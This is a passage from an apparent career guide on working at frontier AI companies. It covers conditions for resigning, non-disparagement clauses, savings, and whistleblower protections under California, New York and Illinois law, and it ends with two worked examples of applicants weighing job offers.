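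Conditions for leaving can also be too strict and make someone leave a good job. In the trial example, leaving a good job loses 5.4 units and staying in a bad one loses 8.6. But the job is more likely to be good, so a condition that always made her leave would do about as badly as one that never did. A first step short of resigning, like the transfer request in the table, reduces the loss from a false alarm.

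She should give the list to two people who have no stake in the company and agree on a date when they will ask her about it. They could also agree that if a condition for leaving has been met, she will resign unless she can persuade both of them that she should stay. The date shouldn't fall just before she receives a batch of shares, because waiting another month will always look sensible then.

### Contracts, savings and whistleblower law

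Before accepting, she also needs to know what she could lose by leaving. A confidentiality clause forbids her to reveal company information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even using publicly known facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although this put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

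An applicant to any company should ask for written answers about what she will have to sign when she leaves, whether shares she has already earned depend on signing it, and whether any agreement forbids her to mention that it exists. She should also ask to see the whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group, ran a campaign asking AI companies to publish theirs, and The Information reported that one of the companies, which it did not name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter.

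Savings matter as much as the contract. If she lives on what the institute would have paid her, keeps a year's expenses outside the company and counts her unsold shares as worth nothing, she can resign without selling her house. Savings also matter for an employee who wants to raise a concern and stay. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that most OpenAI staff work under contracts that the company can end at any time, and that they could lose large future payouts if it dismissed them.

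The law gives her some protection if she reports a danger to the authorities, but how much depends on where she works. *California SB 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own superiors about a catastrophic risk. Once an employee shows that her warning contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway.

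The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out several gaps in the law. The protection for warnings about catastrophic risk covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That could mean anyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team, and a court may have to decide which. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. The danger must also threaten more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue for damages. All employees, however, are protected when they report that a company has broken the law, including by making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

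New York's general labour law is broader in some ways. It also covers former employees and independent contractors, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025). It protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law, and people who refuse to take part in the activity. But she usually has to tell a supervisor and give them time to fix the problem before going to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent or she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and won't act.

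Illinois will add its own protections on January 1, 2027, under a law the governor signed in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers will have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. California's SB 53 already requires the same kind of channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois requirement as going beyond California's rules.

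No single federal law covers whistleblowers in private companies, and Sayidali and colleagues note that existing protections mostly concern specific kinds of wrongdoing. In August 2026, Congress was still considering a bill to protect people who report AI dangers and a similar amendment to the annual defence bill.

Neither California's law nor New York's protects someone who goes straight to a journalist. European Union law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, for instance if the authorities failed to act in time. Company policies also treat the media differently from the authorities. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff may report to an outside authority without telling the company first, but leaking confidential information to the media counts as misconduct. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive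 of any frontier company's, but two months earlier the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) had given Anthropic, OpenAI and Google average scores of only 4.7 to 4.9 out of 10.

Even a good whistleblower law may not help an employee much if nobody can establish why the company dismissed her. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. An employee who plans to speak up should therefore first get legal advice and have enough savings to live on if she loses her job.

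### Two applicants

A security specialist has an offer to protect a frontier company's models from theft. Her other options are a government cybersecurity agency, which she scores at +1, and a bank, at 0. Before the offer came, she estimated that the company job would do 3 units of good and speed up AI by a tenth of a day. The job would do net harm only if $c$ were above 30, three times the top of her range for $c$.

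She asks a critic of the company, who argues that a company nobody can steal from will keep its lead and attract more investment, so she doubles her estimate of the acceleration. At the central value of $c$, which is 4, the job scores 3 − 0.2 × 4 = +2.2. Even if $c$ is 10, it still scores 3 − 0.2 × 10 = +1, as much as the agency.

Her one moral limit is that she won't help make models more capable, and the job doesn't require it. She had already decided to go by the highest central estimate, so she accepts the job. She will review it after a year, and will leave if the company moves her off security work and won't move her back within three months. The deciding fact is that her work does so little to speed up AI, so she doesn't need to know $c$, which she would never have learned on the job.

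A researcher has an offer from a safety team at the same company. The team studies how to keep AI agents following instructions during long tasks. He could instead join a nonprofit that tests models, which he scores at +1, or a university group, which he scores at +0.5. Before the offer, he estimated that the safety job would do 4 units of good and cause half a day of acceleration. At 4 units of harm per day, the job scores 4 − 0.5 × 4 = +2. He too had decided to choose the option with the highest central estimate.

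A former employee he consults suggests asking what became of the team's last three projects. The hiring manager says that two of them went into products, where they let customers give the agents longer tasks, and that the product group now sets half of the team's priorities. The researcher lowers his estimate of the good to 2 units and raises his estimate of the acceleration to a full day. The job now scores 2 − 1 × 4 = −2, and does harm whenever $c$ is above 2.

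He considers taking the job as a six-month trial. But the manager has already told him most of what six months would reveal, so he turns it down and joins the nonprofit. If the company had used all three projects to decide whether its models were safe to release, he would have kept his estimate of +2 and accepted.
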